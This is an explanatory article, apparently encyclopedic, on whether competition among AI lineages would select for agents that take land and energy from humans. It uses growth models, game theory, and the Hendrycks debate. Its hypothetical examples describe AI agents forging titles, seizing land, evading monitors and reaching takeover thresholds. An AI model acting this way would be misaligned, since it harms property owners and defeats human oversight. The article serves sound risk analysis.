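# Competitive selection pressure on AI agents to take resources that humans hold

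## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Competitive selection pressure on AI agents is a hypothesised process in which agents that take land, energy and capital from humans become more common than agents that don't, because taking these resources lets them grow faster. The hypothesis concerns a future in which AI systems own, manage and build things with little human direction. The danger comes from rivalry among many AI agents, most of which may not be hostile to people, whereas most writing about dangerous AI imagines a single hostile or indifferent machine.

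Suppose that AI agents entirely run two equally capable firms, Alder and Birch. Both sell computing and spend their profits on more data centres and more copies of the agents that run them. The best sites are flat, near water and close to a high-voltage line, and some of the families who own them will not sell at any price. Alder's agents leave that land alone, so they lay longer cables to worse sites and open months later. Birch's agents take the land anyway, by forging a title or by driving machines on to it where nobody can stop them. If taking the land costs less, Birch has more to reinvest at the end of the year, and its agents make up a larger share of the next year's AI agents, even if no agent in either firm wanted that result.

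Some landowners already refuse to sell at any price, though humans still run the companies that make the offers. Financial Express' *US Kentucky family turns down $26 million land deal* reports that a family rejected $26 million for nearly half of its 1,200 acres, and that a cattle farmer in the same region refused to sell even after the company invited him to set his own price. BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* reports that Mervin Raudabaugh declined about $15.7 million for 261 acres, then took $1.9 million from a preservation programme in return for keeping the land in farming. Today, a company refused this way mostly has to look elsewhere, because courts and police enforce the owner's property rights.

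The AI-run half of the example is still hypothetical, but lawyers have begun to think about it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes "A-corps", corporations controlled by AI agents. An agent needs computing power to run, so it depends on its corporation's resources, which grow if the agent does well. This arrangement is meant to make agents accountable, because whoever can cut off the resources can influence the agent's choices. The same dependence would let one kind of agent outgrow another.

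The unit that grows is a lineage, meaning an AI agent together with its copies, its successors and the agents it builds. Counting single agents would be impractical because one program can run as ten thousand copies one day and as a single copy the next. Birch is a taking lineage, which expropriates human-held resources when it can. Alder is a restrained lineage. Human-held resources are the land, energy, minerals, infrastructure and financial claims that people or their institutions own, including assets such as a pension fund's shares. Selection pressure is the tendency of a trait to become more common because its bearers grow or persist more than others do. It can act on firms, bacteria or software without anyone doing the selecting.

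### The five premises

The argument, laid out in full, has five premises:

1. Many AI lineages compete. They differ in how they treat human holdings, and they pass the difference on.
2. Human-held resources are large enough, at the time that counts, to affect growth.
3. Taking them costs less than buying them or doing without.
4. No convention or enforcement makes taking unprofitable.
5. Restrained lineages cannot catch up, and nothing ends the competition.

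If all five hold, human holdings shrink, whatever most AI agents prefer.

Three of these premises make assumptions that are easy to miss. Premise 1 assumes inheritance, which is easy to grant for exact copies but much less obvious for a successor trained from scratch on new data. Premise 2 depends on timing, since a farm in Kentucky could matter a great deal to a lineage that needs its next power connection this year and hardly at all to one with factories in orbit. Premise 5 requires a lasting advantage, and Birch's lead would be only temporary if Alder could make up the lost months a decade later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) touches on both timing and lasting advantage in its discussion of very fast industrial growth. It suggests that newly valuable resources could reward whoever is most willing to grab them first, which would select for the least conscientious actors.

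Premises 3 and 4 each cover part of what an AI agent stands to lose by taking resources. Premise 3 covers the effort and resources that the taking requires, and the risk of damaging what the agent wants. Premise 4 covers how others respond, whether through a custom among AI agents or a court that humans run. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) combines both parts in one example, in which an AI needs zinc that humans own and either buys or steals it, whichever is cheaper. When humans would lose more by letting a theft pass than by punishing it, their threat to punish is credible, and even an AI that gives human welfare no weight will buy.

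How much punishment is enough? Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, derives a condition, in what is the most formal treatment of the problem so far. (Mohseni lists Dan Hendrycks, who put the case in evolutionary terms, among those who had reached a similar conclusion informally.) AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant, one that cares about human welfare, leaves humans a share *x* of the resources; a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction *σ* of what it has. Misaligned variants then spread, starting from a few, exactly when

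*σq* < *x*.

Suppose restrained lineages leave humans 5% of all resources, and monitors strip each taker they catch of 40% of its resources. If they catch one taker in ten, the expected loss is 4%, less than the 5% that taking gains, so taking spreads. If they catch one in five, the expected loss is 8%, and taking dies out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as takers multiply. With the same 8% loss and 5% gain, Mohseni's formula then gives a tipping point at 1 − 5/8, so once takers exceed 37.5% of the population, they take over.

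Mohseni assumes that variants which keep more resources spread at the expense of the others, so the result takes premises 1 and 2 for granted. The condition does show how demanding premise 4 is, and it gives some support to the argument's critics, because the less that restrained lineages leave to humans, the smaller the sanction needed to protect it. A population of AI agents that gives up a thousandth of its resources for human use needs an expected penalty of only a thousandth to keep takers rare.

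Someone who gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.8 and treats them as independent should believe the conclusion on these grounds with a probability of about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But the premises are probably not independent. If AI agents were far stronger than any human state, seizing resources would take little effort and human courts would be weak, so premises 3 and 4 tend to be true or false together, which raises the joint probability.

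### What follows if the premises hold

The conclusion is about who ends up holding resources, and it does not require that AI agents hate humans or seek power for its own sake. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of a company that might gladly switch to a less dangerous pesticide. The switch would cost more, and the company would lose the market to a seller using the cheaper pesticide, so nobody would end up better off. Mohseni likewise makes no claim about the inner states of AI systems, and uses a population's "preferences" to mean a summary of what its members reliably do.

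The selection argument differs from a more familiar one, instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to acquire resources. If that thesis is right, most AI lineages take resources from the start, and selection changes little. The selection argument is meant to hold even if the thesis is mostly wrong, because it requires only a few lineages that take resources at the beginning and enough time for selection to act.

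People could be richer than they are now even if their share of resources shrinks, provided the economy grows enough. In the form of the argument that Mohseni uses for calculations, human welfare depends on humans' share of resources multiplied by how productive those resources are. If AI makes resources twenty times as productive, humans can live as well as before on a twentieth of the total. Someone could reasonably accept that the human share will shrink and not mind much. But if the premises hold, selection would keep reducing that share below a twentieth, because a lineage that leaves humans nothing outgrows one that leaves them a twentieth.

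Humans could lose an asset through seizure, sale or damage. Expropriation means taking an asset from its holder without the holder's free consent or fair payment. Seizure is the clearest case, but a sale made under threat also counts. Eminent domain, a government's power to compel a sale, is a borderline case because the owner is compensated but does not consent. BGR mentions it as one of the ways data-centre developers already get land. An AI-run firm with influence over a county board could expropriate people while following every legal formality.

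A free sale differs from taking because the owner gets a price she likes and nobody has wronged her, but human holdings still fall if enough owners sell. Mohseni points out that humans can lose land, energy and materials simply because AI systems outbid them, without any war. A farmer can refuse to sell a field she already owns, but AI systems can outbid her for electricity, fuel and feed, month after month, until she sells the field to pay for them. So Alder might still end up with most of the county even if it respects every refusal, because its restraint only protects people who can afford to keep refusing.

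Industry can damage human property as a by-product, for example through pollution, which Thompson treats as a kind of theft. Such damage can also spread under competition, but because competition favours cheap production, not a readiness to take.

### One dominant AI or many

The argument assumes a multipolar world, one with several powerful agents or groups, none able to dictate to the rest. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the term more loosely, as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The opposite is a singleton, a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent competition beneath it. A singleton could be one AI, a world government, or a binding treaty among AI agents.

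A singleton, a single AI without rivals, faces no selection pressure to take resources from humans, because no competitor can outgrow it. It could expropriate everyone, or it could leave human-owned farms alone and grow a little more slowly without being overtaken. Its values determine which it does, so a world with one AI is a gamble on a single set of values. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) calls the single-AI future "monotheism" and the many-AI future "polytheism", and treats monotheism as a future in which alignment has to work at the first attempt.

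The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein tentatively favour many AIs over a single winner. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely a single winner is once strategic, power-seeking AI exists, they imagine that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values. With one winner, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a friendly ruler. With a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will be advocates for humanity, which may be enough to matter in a coalition. They concede that long wars among AIs could make humans a "civilian casualty".

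The selection argument implies that the share of friendly AIs may not stay at ten per cent, which is their share on the day they are built. If friendliness includes leaving human property alone, and if that slows growth, the share falls to eight per cent and then three, and the coalition loses its members without any war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with a one-shot conflict and do not model growth afterwards, so their draft does not rule this out. Their case for many AIs holds only if at least one of the five premises is false.

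Thompson also thinks competition between AIs helps humans, but for a different reason. If an AI takes everything its human neighbours have, they move their production to the territory of a rival that takes less, and the first AI is poorer from then on. A patient AI therefore skims, taking only part of what humans produce. Suppose that stealing everything yields 10 this year and 2 in each later year, while skimming yields 6 every year. Skimming is then the better choice for any AI that values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Thompson thinks even a lone dominant AI would show restraint, because it benefits from what humans produce later, but ranks that case as worse for humans than competition.

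This objection is serious, but it works much better for assets that can move, such as a workforce and some machinery, than for land, rivers and ore bodies, which are the holdings Birch wanted. It also matters whether the humans contribute anything. Thompson's AI refrains from taking more because people who have lost everything stop producing zinc, but an AI that can mine the zinc without them has no such reason. Mohseni similarly finds that competition among AIs for human partners raises the human share only up to the fraction of AI output that depends on human cooperation, which falls to zero as that dependence ends.

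Which kind of world to expect is an open question. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce it to three lengths of time: how long the leading AI needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable a rival, how long the rival needs to prepare a defence, and how far the rival lags behind. One AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The chance of a single winner depends heavily on the inputs. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, all in the same unit, a single winner is practically certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the chance drops to about 0.3%. For two AIs, they provisionally lean towards a single winner, partly because in cybersecurity a poorly funded attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while the defender has to find nearly all of them. Adding more AIs, each unsure whether it is ahead, makes a single winner less likely, because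 an attacker must beat every rival at once and may be attacked while it prepares. They assume throughout that the AIs cannot bargain, and they acknowledge that if trade is valuable enough to make a deal hold, an outcome with several AIs becomes more likely.

Other writers mostly argue from how technology progresses. Millidge expects many AIs, arguing that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build and the leading competitors are close together. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also argues for taking a future with many AIs seriously, but notes that most scenarios in which advanced AI arrives within a few years lean towards one dominant power. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is about nations, but its reasoning also applies to AIs. It argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive advantage one after another without any of them using it to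 entrench itself.

The two futures can also come in sequence, with some years of rivalry and then a winner. Selection would act only during those years, which may be too few to change the mix of AI agents much. But if the winner got ahead by taking control of humans' power stations and land, it would be a taking lineage.

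## How taking can spread when no agent wants it

Taking could become common in two ways that are easy to confuse. In selection, lineages of agents that take resources outgrow more restrained ones, without any agent changing its mind. This requires growth and inheritance, and may need centuries. In pre-emption, an agent that would rather humans kept their land takes it anyway, because it expects a rival to take it otherwise. This could happen between two identical agents in an afternoon, since it requires only that each fears the other will act first.

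### Selection: shares follow growth

Suppose, with invented figures, that Alder and Birch each start with 100 units of capital, and that Alder grows by 5% a year and Birch by 6%. After one year they have 105 and 106, and Birch's share of the total has gone from 50% to 50.24%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the general rule: a type's share in the next generation is its present share, multiplied by its own fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population. For Birch that is 0.5 × 1.06 ÷ 1.055. Over very short steps the rule turns into the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. With growth rates standing for fitness, its simplest form is

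d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*g* − *ḡ*)

where *x* is a lineage's share of the total, *g* is its growth rate, and *ḡ* is the average growth rate of all lineages, weighted by their shares. In words, a lineage's share rises for as long as it grows faster than the average and falls for as long as it grows more slowly.

According to SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, the players in such a process don't need to be rational, only to have strategies that they pass on to their offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a population of cooperators and defectors. Defectors do better than cooperators in every mix, so each generation contains fewer cooperators than the last.

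With only two lineages it is easier to follow the ratio of their sizes, *R*:

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × exp((*g*₁ − *g*₂)*t*)

How fast Birch outgrows Alder depends only on the gap between their growth rates. If Birch grows one percentage point a year faster and the gap lasts, Birch becomes a hundred times Alder's size when exp(0.01*t) = 100, which takes about 460 years. With a ten-point gap, it takes about 46 years. A taking lineage that starts as a thousandth of the population and grows one point a year faster than the rest takes about 690 years to reach half.

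These are long times, but the gap could widen faster if the whole economy sped up. Suppose taking makes a lineage grow 10% faster than it otherwise would, whatever its growth rate. The taker then gains one extra doubling for every ten that the restrained lineage completes, so a hundredfold lead takes about 66 of the restrained lineage's doublings. At one doubling a year, that is 66 years. At one a month, it is five and a half years. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), physical infrastructure could plausibly double in weeks at the limits of technology.

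But 66 doublings is an enormous amount of growth. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that already used all the sunlight falling on Earth could double only about thirty times before it was using the sun's entire output. After thirty doublings, the 10% advantage produces an eightfold lead. Growth within one solar system could therefore end before selection on a small advantage was complete.

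A restrained lineage, like the humans, could also grow richer while its share fell. Alder would shrink in absolute terms only if the lineages competed for something limited. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) describes such competition among molecules that copy themselves exponentially from a common resource. The type with the greatest capacity for growth levels off, while every other type declines and eventually disappears.

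### What a single seizure changes

All of this assumes a lasting gap in growth rates, and it is not obvious that stealing a farm produces one. A seizure adds to a lineage's resources but does not, by itself, make each unit of them grow faster.

Suppose Alder and Birch each have 100 units and grow at 5% a year, and Birch takes 10 units from humans, once. Birch now has 52% of their combined total and Alder 48%. A century later both are more than a hundred times larger, but their shares are the same. Birch has gained only a permanent head start of about two years. Forethought makes the same point about countries. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size. Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), relies on a related symmetry, which he credits to Jessica Taylor. If unaligned AI controls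 1% of resources, and humans divide the other 99% among 99 groups that each acquire influence as effectively as the AI does, each group should end up with about as much as the AI.

This seriously limits the selection argument, because a farm can only be stolen once. Even if Birch doubled in size by taking everything humans owned, Alder would still hold a third of the two firms' combined resources. People would have lost everything, yet restraint would still be common among AI agents. Restraint dies out only if seizures recur, if larger stocks grow faster, or if having more resources decides who wins a contest.

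If Birch seizes 10 units every year, its lead over Alder climbs towards three to one and levels off, because 10 units soon become trivial next to Birch's own growth. For the lead to keep widening, the amount Birch takes has to grow as fast as Birch does, so human holdings would have to keep growing at that pace even while Birch was taking from them.

That could happen if humans received a continuing income from the AI economy, such as dividends or a tax. A restrained lineage would then give up part of its earnings every year. Mohseni's model works this way, so the aligned variant's disadvantage never ends. If Alder would otherwise grow at 5% a year but pays a twentieth of its profits to humans, it grows at 4.75%, and Birch, which still grows at 5%, is a hundred times larger after about 1,840 years. In the long run, a lineage therefore gives up less by leaving people's existing property alone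 than by paying them a fixed share of its income for ever.

**Larger stocks that grow faster.** Whether Birch's 10 units fade, persist or snowball depends on how growth varies with size. Biologists studying the origin of life use a simple law for this, which Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, set out as

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*q*

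where *x* is now the size of a population, *k* is how efficiently it grows, and *q* is how strongly growth depends on size. When *q* is 1, growth is exponential. When *q* is below 1, each unit adds less as the population gets bigger, and when *q* is above 1, each unit adds more. The figures below are invented, and Alder starts with 100 units growing at 5% a year in every case.

| Value of *q* | Birch gains 10% once | Birch's *k* is 10% higher for good, from an equal start |
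|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | The lead fades: Birch has 50.7% after a century and tends to 50% | Birch's share settles at 55% |
| 1 | Birch stays at 52% | Birch is a hundred times larger after about 920 years |
| 2 | Birch is 11 times larger after 18 years | Birch is 10 times larger after 18 years |

(With *q* at 2 the formula gives Birch infinite wealth soon after year 18, so something would have to slow it before then.)

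Karev and Koonin call the outcome "survival of everybody" when *q* is below 1, survival of the fittest when it is 1, and "survival of the common" when it is above 1. In that last case, growth speeds up with size, so a lineage that starts out larger can beat a more efficient one. If Birch's *k* is 10% higher than Alder's but Birch starts at half Alder's size, Birch falls further and further behind. Accelerating growth therefore helps takers only if they are already large, and it would protect restrained lineages that got a big enough head start.

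It is unclear whether a larger AI lineage would grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought thinks something like this is likely for whole countries, because once AI can do the work, output can buy more AI labour, which produces more output. The historical record doesn't settle whether the larger of two rivals grows faster. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that growth rates have risen greatly over the past 10,000 years, but that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

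Forethought also raises two objections to its own argument, and both apply to firms like Alder and Birch. One is that if the two trade freely, their joint economy grows, so Birch's extra 10 units speed up Alder's growth as well. Forethought concludes that to outgrow everyone else, a country needs more than half of world output and a willingness to lose some trade. With only two lineages, Birch's 52% is just over half. Among twenty equal lineages, the same seizure would raise Birch's share from 5% to about 5.5%, and the other nineteen could trade with each other.

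The other objection, which Forethought finds more convincing, is that those who are behind can copy what the leader had to invent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know the secrets. That seems right about human spies, but using AI researchers does less to stop a rival from buying a robot and taking it apart, one of Forethought's own examples.

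A lineage's growth could also slow as it gets larger. The molecules that Karev and Koonin discuss stick to their own copies, and Kovács and colleagues explain that a strand cannot replicate while it is paired, so each type mostly limits its own growth. An AI lineage that had used up its best sites or oversupplied its own market would be limited in a similar way, though I know of no evidence that AI-run firms would follow the same growth curve.

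Kovács and colleagues also show that this protection is fragile. When they add one exponentially growing type to a self-limiting community, that type absorbs every increase in the total, even if it copies itself more slowly than the others. If taking human land let one lineage of agents escape the crowding that held back the rest, that lineage might do the same.

**A small lead can decide a later contest.** Suppose Alder and Birch later compete for something neither owns yet, such as resources in space. If they divide it in proportion to their strength, Birch gets 52% and the earlier seizure makes little difference. If the stronger side gets everything, 52% of the strength is enough to win it all, so one stolen farm could settle the outcome. Forethought treats how such resources would be divided as a key uncertainty, and asks whether a country with 60% of world output could grab more than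 90% of the solar system's resources. A seizure matters here only if it comes before the contest and the contest is close.

Growing faster than competitors can also make collapse more likely. *Population cycles and species diversity in dynamic Kill-the-Winner model of microbial ecosystems* models microbes in which the fastest growers become abundant more often, and so collapse more often, which cancels their advantage. But these collapses only save species that grow nearly as fast as the leaders. In a typical run, the three fastest of eight species survived and the five slower ones died out.

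### Pre-emption: taking out of fear

Humans can lose everything to pre-emption even if no lineage's share changes. If Alder and Birch each take half of a valley that humans hold, they remain as equal as before, so selection has had no difference between them to act on.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis analyses the same problem among states by comparing two games. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter would most like to cooperate, but will do so only if he trusts the others to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

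Both games can arise over the same valley. Suppose humans own it, and Alder and Birch must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to leave it or take it. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything each agent cares about, including human ownership.

| | Rival leaves | Rival takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves | 10 | 2 |
| Agent takes | 8 or 12 | 5 |

If a lone taker gets 8, the game is a Stag Hunt. An agent that expects its rival to leave the valley alone should leave it alone too, because 10 beats 8. An agent that expects its rival to take should also take, because 5 beats 2. Mutual restraint and mutual taking are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Leaving has the higher expected payoff only if the agent thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to leave.

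That much trust is harder to reach with more rivals. If a single taker is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone, and an agent has ten rivals that are each independently 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten do so is just under 60%. Talking about the problem can make it worse because, as Jervis points out, a player who voices suspicion gives the others more reason to fear that he will defect. He adds that leaders cannot bind their successors. An AI lineage has the same difficulty when its next model comes from fresh training.

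If a lone taker gets 12, trust no longer helps, because an agent does better by taking whether its rival leaves the resources alone (12 against 10) or takes them (5 against 2). Both agents therefore take and get 5, although both would prefer the 10 they would each get under human ownership. Each would most like to be the only taker, whereas in the Stag Hunt every agent's first choice is human ownership, though the agents can still fail to keep it.

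Jervis cites a British army memo of 1903 that applies this reasoning to building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, both would have wasted a good deal of money. The memo concluded that Britain should build, and Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

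### Which game the agents are in

The difference between 8 and 12 depends largely on what a lone taker can do with its lead. If Birch's extra power stations let it disable Alder, taking alone is very valuable. If Alder can easily defend itself, Birch gains only the electricity. Jervis calls this the balance between offence and defence, and argues that when expansion is the only route to security, even states content with what they have "must then act like aggressors".

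In the summer of 1914, the same governments felt strong pressure to attack on land but prepared to defend themselves at sea. On land, both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable advantage. At sea, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts favoured the defender. They were wrong about the land war, where trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, so what agents believe about the balance between attack and defence can matter as much as the balance itself. If Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right that attackers have the edge in cybersecurity, AI agents may feel pressure to attack first, as the armies did.

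How much trust the Stag Hunt requires depends mostly on the payoff for an agent that holds back while its rival takes. If that payoff rises from 2 to 4, holding back is worthwhile as long as the agent thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to do the same. If it rises above 5, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive a surprise can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait because the sea protected it, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, had to respond early. Jervis applies the same reasoning to white property owners in Rhodesia, who might all stay if most others stayed but would want to leave first if there was going to be an exodus. He argues that guaranteeing fair payment to those who left would make the owners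 more likely to stay, because they would lose less by waiting.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of rivalry without a central authority, and that the real problem is how to enforce agreements. The valley game is crude because it has only one move, the agents cannot see each other, and the human owners do nothing. Agents that could watch each other and respond would have more ways to hold back, and owners who fought would make the valley less attractive to both agents.

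The valley table can also describe selection if the payoffs represent growth and many lineages play the game repeatedly in random pairs. If a lone taker gets 12, takers always grow faster. If a lone taker gets 8, restraint spreads when more than 60% of the population already practises it and disappears when fewer do. This is the same 60% that earlier measured a degree of trust.

But what agents prefer can differ from what makes them grow. Suppose a lone taker gains 12 units and two takers gain 9 each, while agents still get 10 each if both refrain and 2 if they refrain while the other takes. Suppose also that agents dislike expropriating people as much as they would dislike losing 4 units. They then value taking at 8 alone and 5 together, which makes their choice a Stag Hunt, and if they trusted each other enough, humans would keep the valley. The growth payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma,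 so a lineage without this dislike of expropriation would outgrow them for as long as the game went on, however much they trusted one another.

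## The evolutionary version of the argument and its critics

Natural selection can change how AI agents treat human property only if their lineages differ in that treatment, pass the difference on, and grow faster or slower because of it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will meet conditions like these, and that the most successful AI agents will probably be selfish. His critics mostly agree that AI systems evolve in some sense, but doubt that this kind of evolution favours selfishness.

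### Why AI development could count as evolution

Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to languages or software. One of his examples is Internet Explorer, which lost its users as more and more pages failed to work in it. Microsoft eventually moved to a browser that uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

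Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary because companies and armies will adapt them to different jobs. Later models resemble earlier ones because developers often build new models by modifying old ones, and reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train from scratch. People also make more copies of some agents, such as those that are accurate, cheap or awkward to switch off. Because an AI generation could last minutes, he thinks selection could change AI agents in a year as much as it changes animals in thousands of years.

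So many things meet these conditions that meeting them proves little about any particular trait. Hendrycks also gives a stricter version, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait itself must help cause the difference in success and carry over to later generations. Premise 1 requires the conditions to hold for respect for a farmer's title deed, but reused training data might pass on that respect much less reliably than skill at arithmetic.

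Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which leads the mothers to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would leave fewer copies of itself. For AI, he compares an agent with the rule "don't break the law" and one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe, so he expects it to do better.

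Birch's agents follow the second rule when they forge a title. But an agent can also lose business by having extra options. If landowners could tell that Alder's agents would never forge a title, some might let Alder survey their land and keep Birch out.

### Why cooperation might leave humans out

Natural selection has also produced sterile worker ants and vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours. Hendrycks therefore has to explain why the mechanisms that made these animals cooperate would not protect humans from AI agents.

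Ants help their relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help spreads when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is what helping costs the helper, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Between copies of one AI agent *r* is close to 1. Between an AI agent and a human it is about 0, so even a huge benefit to the human does not satisfy the rule. Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AI agents favour each other.

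Evolution can favour cooperation through reciprocity, as when vampire bats share blood because the favour may be returned. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity would protect humans only while they had something to offer AI agents, and points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Selection between groups can also favour cooperation, but it has a similar limit. A group of AI agents would gain from including humans only if the humans made it more effective. Members of a group can also help each other while attacking outsiders, as chimpanzees do when they are vicious to other troops.

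Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent agents would be more moral. This would protect people only if AI agents could discover moral truths by reasoning, those truths were good for humans, and the agents acted on them. He grants that all of this could be true but thinks it reckless to rely on it.

Hendrycks's case against reciprocity is weaker than it looks for property, because an owner can have something to offer even if her labour is worthless. A family that owns flat land next to a high-voltage line can trade with a much more intelligent buyer, provided the buyer cannot simply take the land. Whether reciprocity protects an owner depends on how hard or risky it is to take her property, so Hendrycks cannot rule it out from the gap in ability alone.

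### From selfishness to taking

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers much more than theft. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates his argument and counts AIs as selfish when they help people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to interpret, because that reduces human control. Hendrycks also counts an AI as selfish when it does a job so well that a person loses that job. A lineage of AIs could be very selfish in this sense by becoming popular and hard to replace, while paying the asking price for all the land it uses.

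Such a lineage starts to expropriate people only if a resource they own limits how fast the lineage can spread (premise 2), seizing that resource takes less than buying it or finding a substitute (premise 3), and the expected penalty is small (premise 4). Hendrycks suggests that AI agents become fitter by using more energy, or by spreading their information through more space and time. He also compares humans to gorillas, which are at risk of extinction although few people wish them harm. Both points give a reason to expect pressure on human holdings, but neither shows that theft would be the easiest way to get them. His paper therefore mostly supports premise 1.

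### Could a slight concern for humans survive?

Even if most AI agents are selfish, some may care about people a little. Christiano has argued that AI systems could plausibly be at least somewhat kind to weaker agents, and that humans already spend much more than a millionth of their resources protecting such agents. A civilisation that filled the solar system could support a great many people with a millionth of its resources.

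Some participants in online debates reply that competition would erode this concern. AI systems would build other AI systems, and those best at seizing resources and building successors that do the same would multiply. The process would end when AI agents learned to coordinate, for example by inspecting each other's code and agreeing not to waste resources on fighting. Whatever values they had by then could last indefinitely. On this view, the outcome depends on how many generations of competition come before coordination.

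Simple arithmetic suggests that selection would remove a very slight concern for people very slowly. If two lineages start out equal and one grows more slowly by a fraction *ε* because it cares about people, its share falls from 50% to 1% after the other has doubled about 6.6/*ε* times. If caring slows its growth by a millionth, that takes 6.6 million doublings, far more than growth within one solar system would allow.

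Erosion is a real danger if concern for people puts an agent at a disadvantage beyond the resources it sets aside. An agent that has to check every plan for its effects on people spends computing time on the checks and loses some design shortcuts. The disadvantage is also likely to be greatest at the beginning, when humans hold much of the available resources. If Alder's agents have to build around every town in the county, their concern could reduce their growth by a twentieth in the years when an early lead matters.

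A patient agent could avoid this disadvantage by competing as hard as any rival now and being generous once the AI agents had made a secure agreement. Its concern for people would survive the competition, but people would already have lost the farms it took. A stronger wish in the same agent can also override slight concern, as it does in people who give money to protect animals but eat meat.

### Breeding and wild selection

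In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but think we can infer little from this about what AI agents will be like. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian case, copying is accurate but imperfect, changes are mostly small, and offspring inherit only from a few parents. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes and borrow from competitors. If Birch grows faster partly because it has better cooling systems, Alder can copy those systems without also forging titles.

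Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents do the selecting. Many breeds of dog are gentle because people killed, or refused to breed from, dogs that attacked humans. The dogs varied, their puppies inherited the variation, and some dogs left more puppies than others. This met all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the outcome was obedience. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a definition that includes breeding to show that AI systems evolve, but bases his conclusions about selfishness on what happens in the wild.

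Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. If AI agents began to copy themselves and compete for computing power and money without human supervision, they would have "gone feral". Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

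Simple arithmetic supports the comparison with dogs by showing that a small correction to each generation can outweigh a small advantage in growth. Suppose Birch's agents multiply by 1.06 a year and Alder's by 1.05, but human developers retrain Birch's successors each year, which makes one in a hundred of them restrained. The number of takers then grows by a factor of 1.06 × 0.99 ≈ 1.049 a year, slightly less than Alder's 1.05, so takers slowly become a smaller share of all agents.

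But the developers have to want to make that correction. Hendrycks argues that companies under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, and that an AI bred for this purpose might as well be a product of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case for nuclear power, and argue that competition need not erode safety when consumers want it and regulation and liability are strict.

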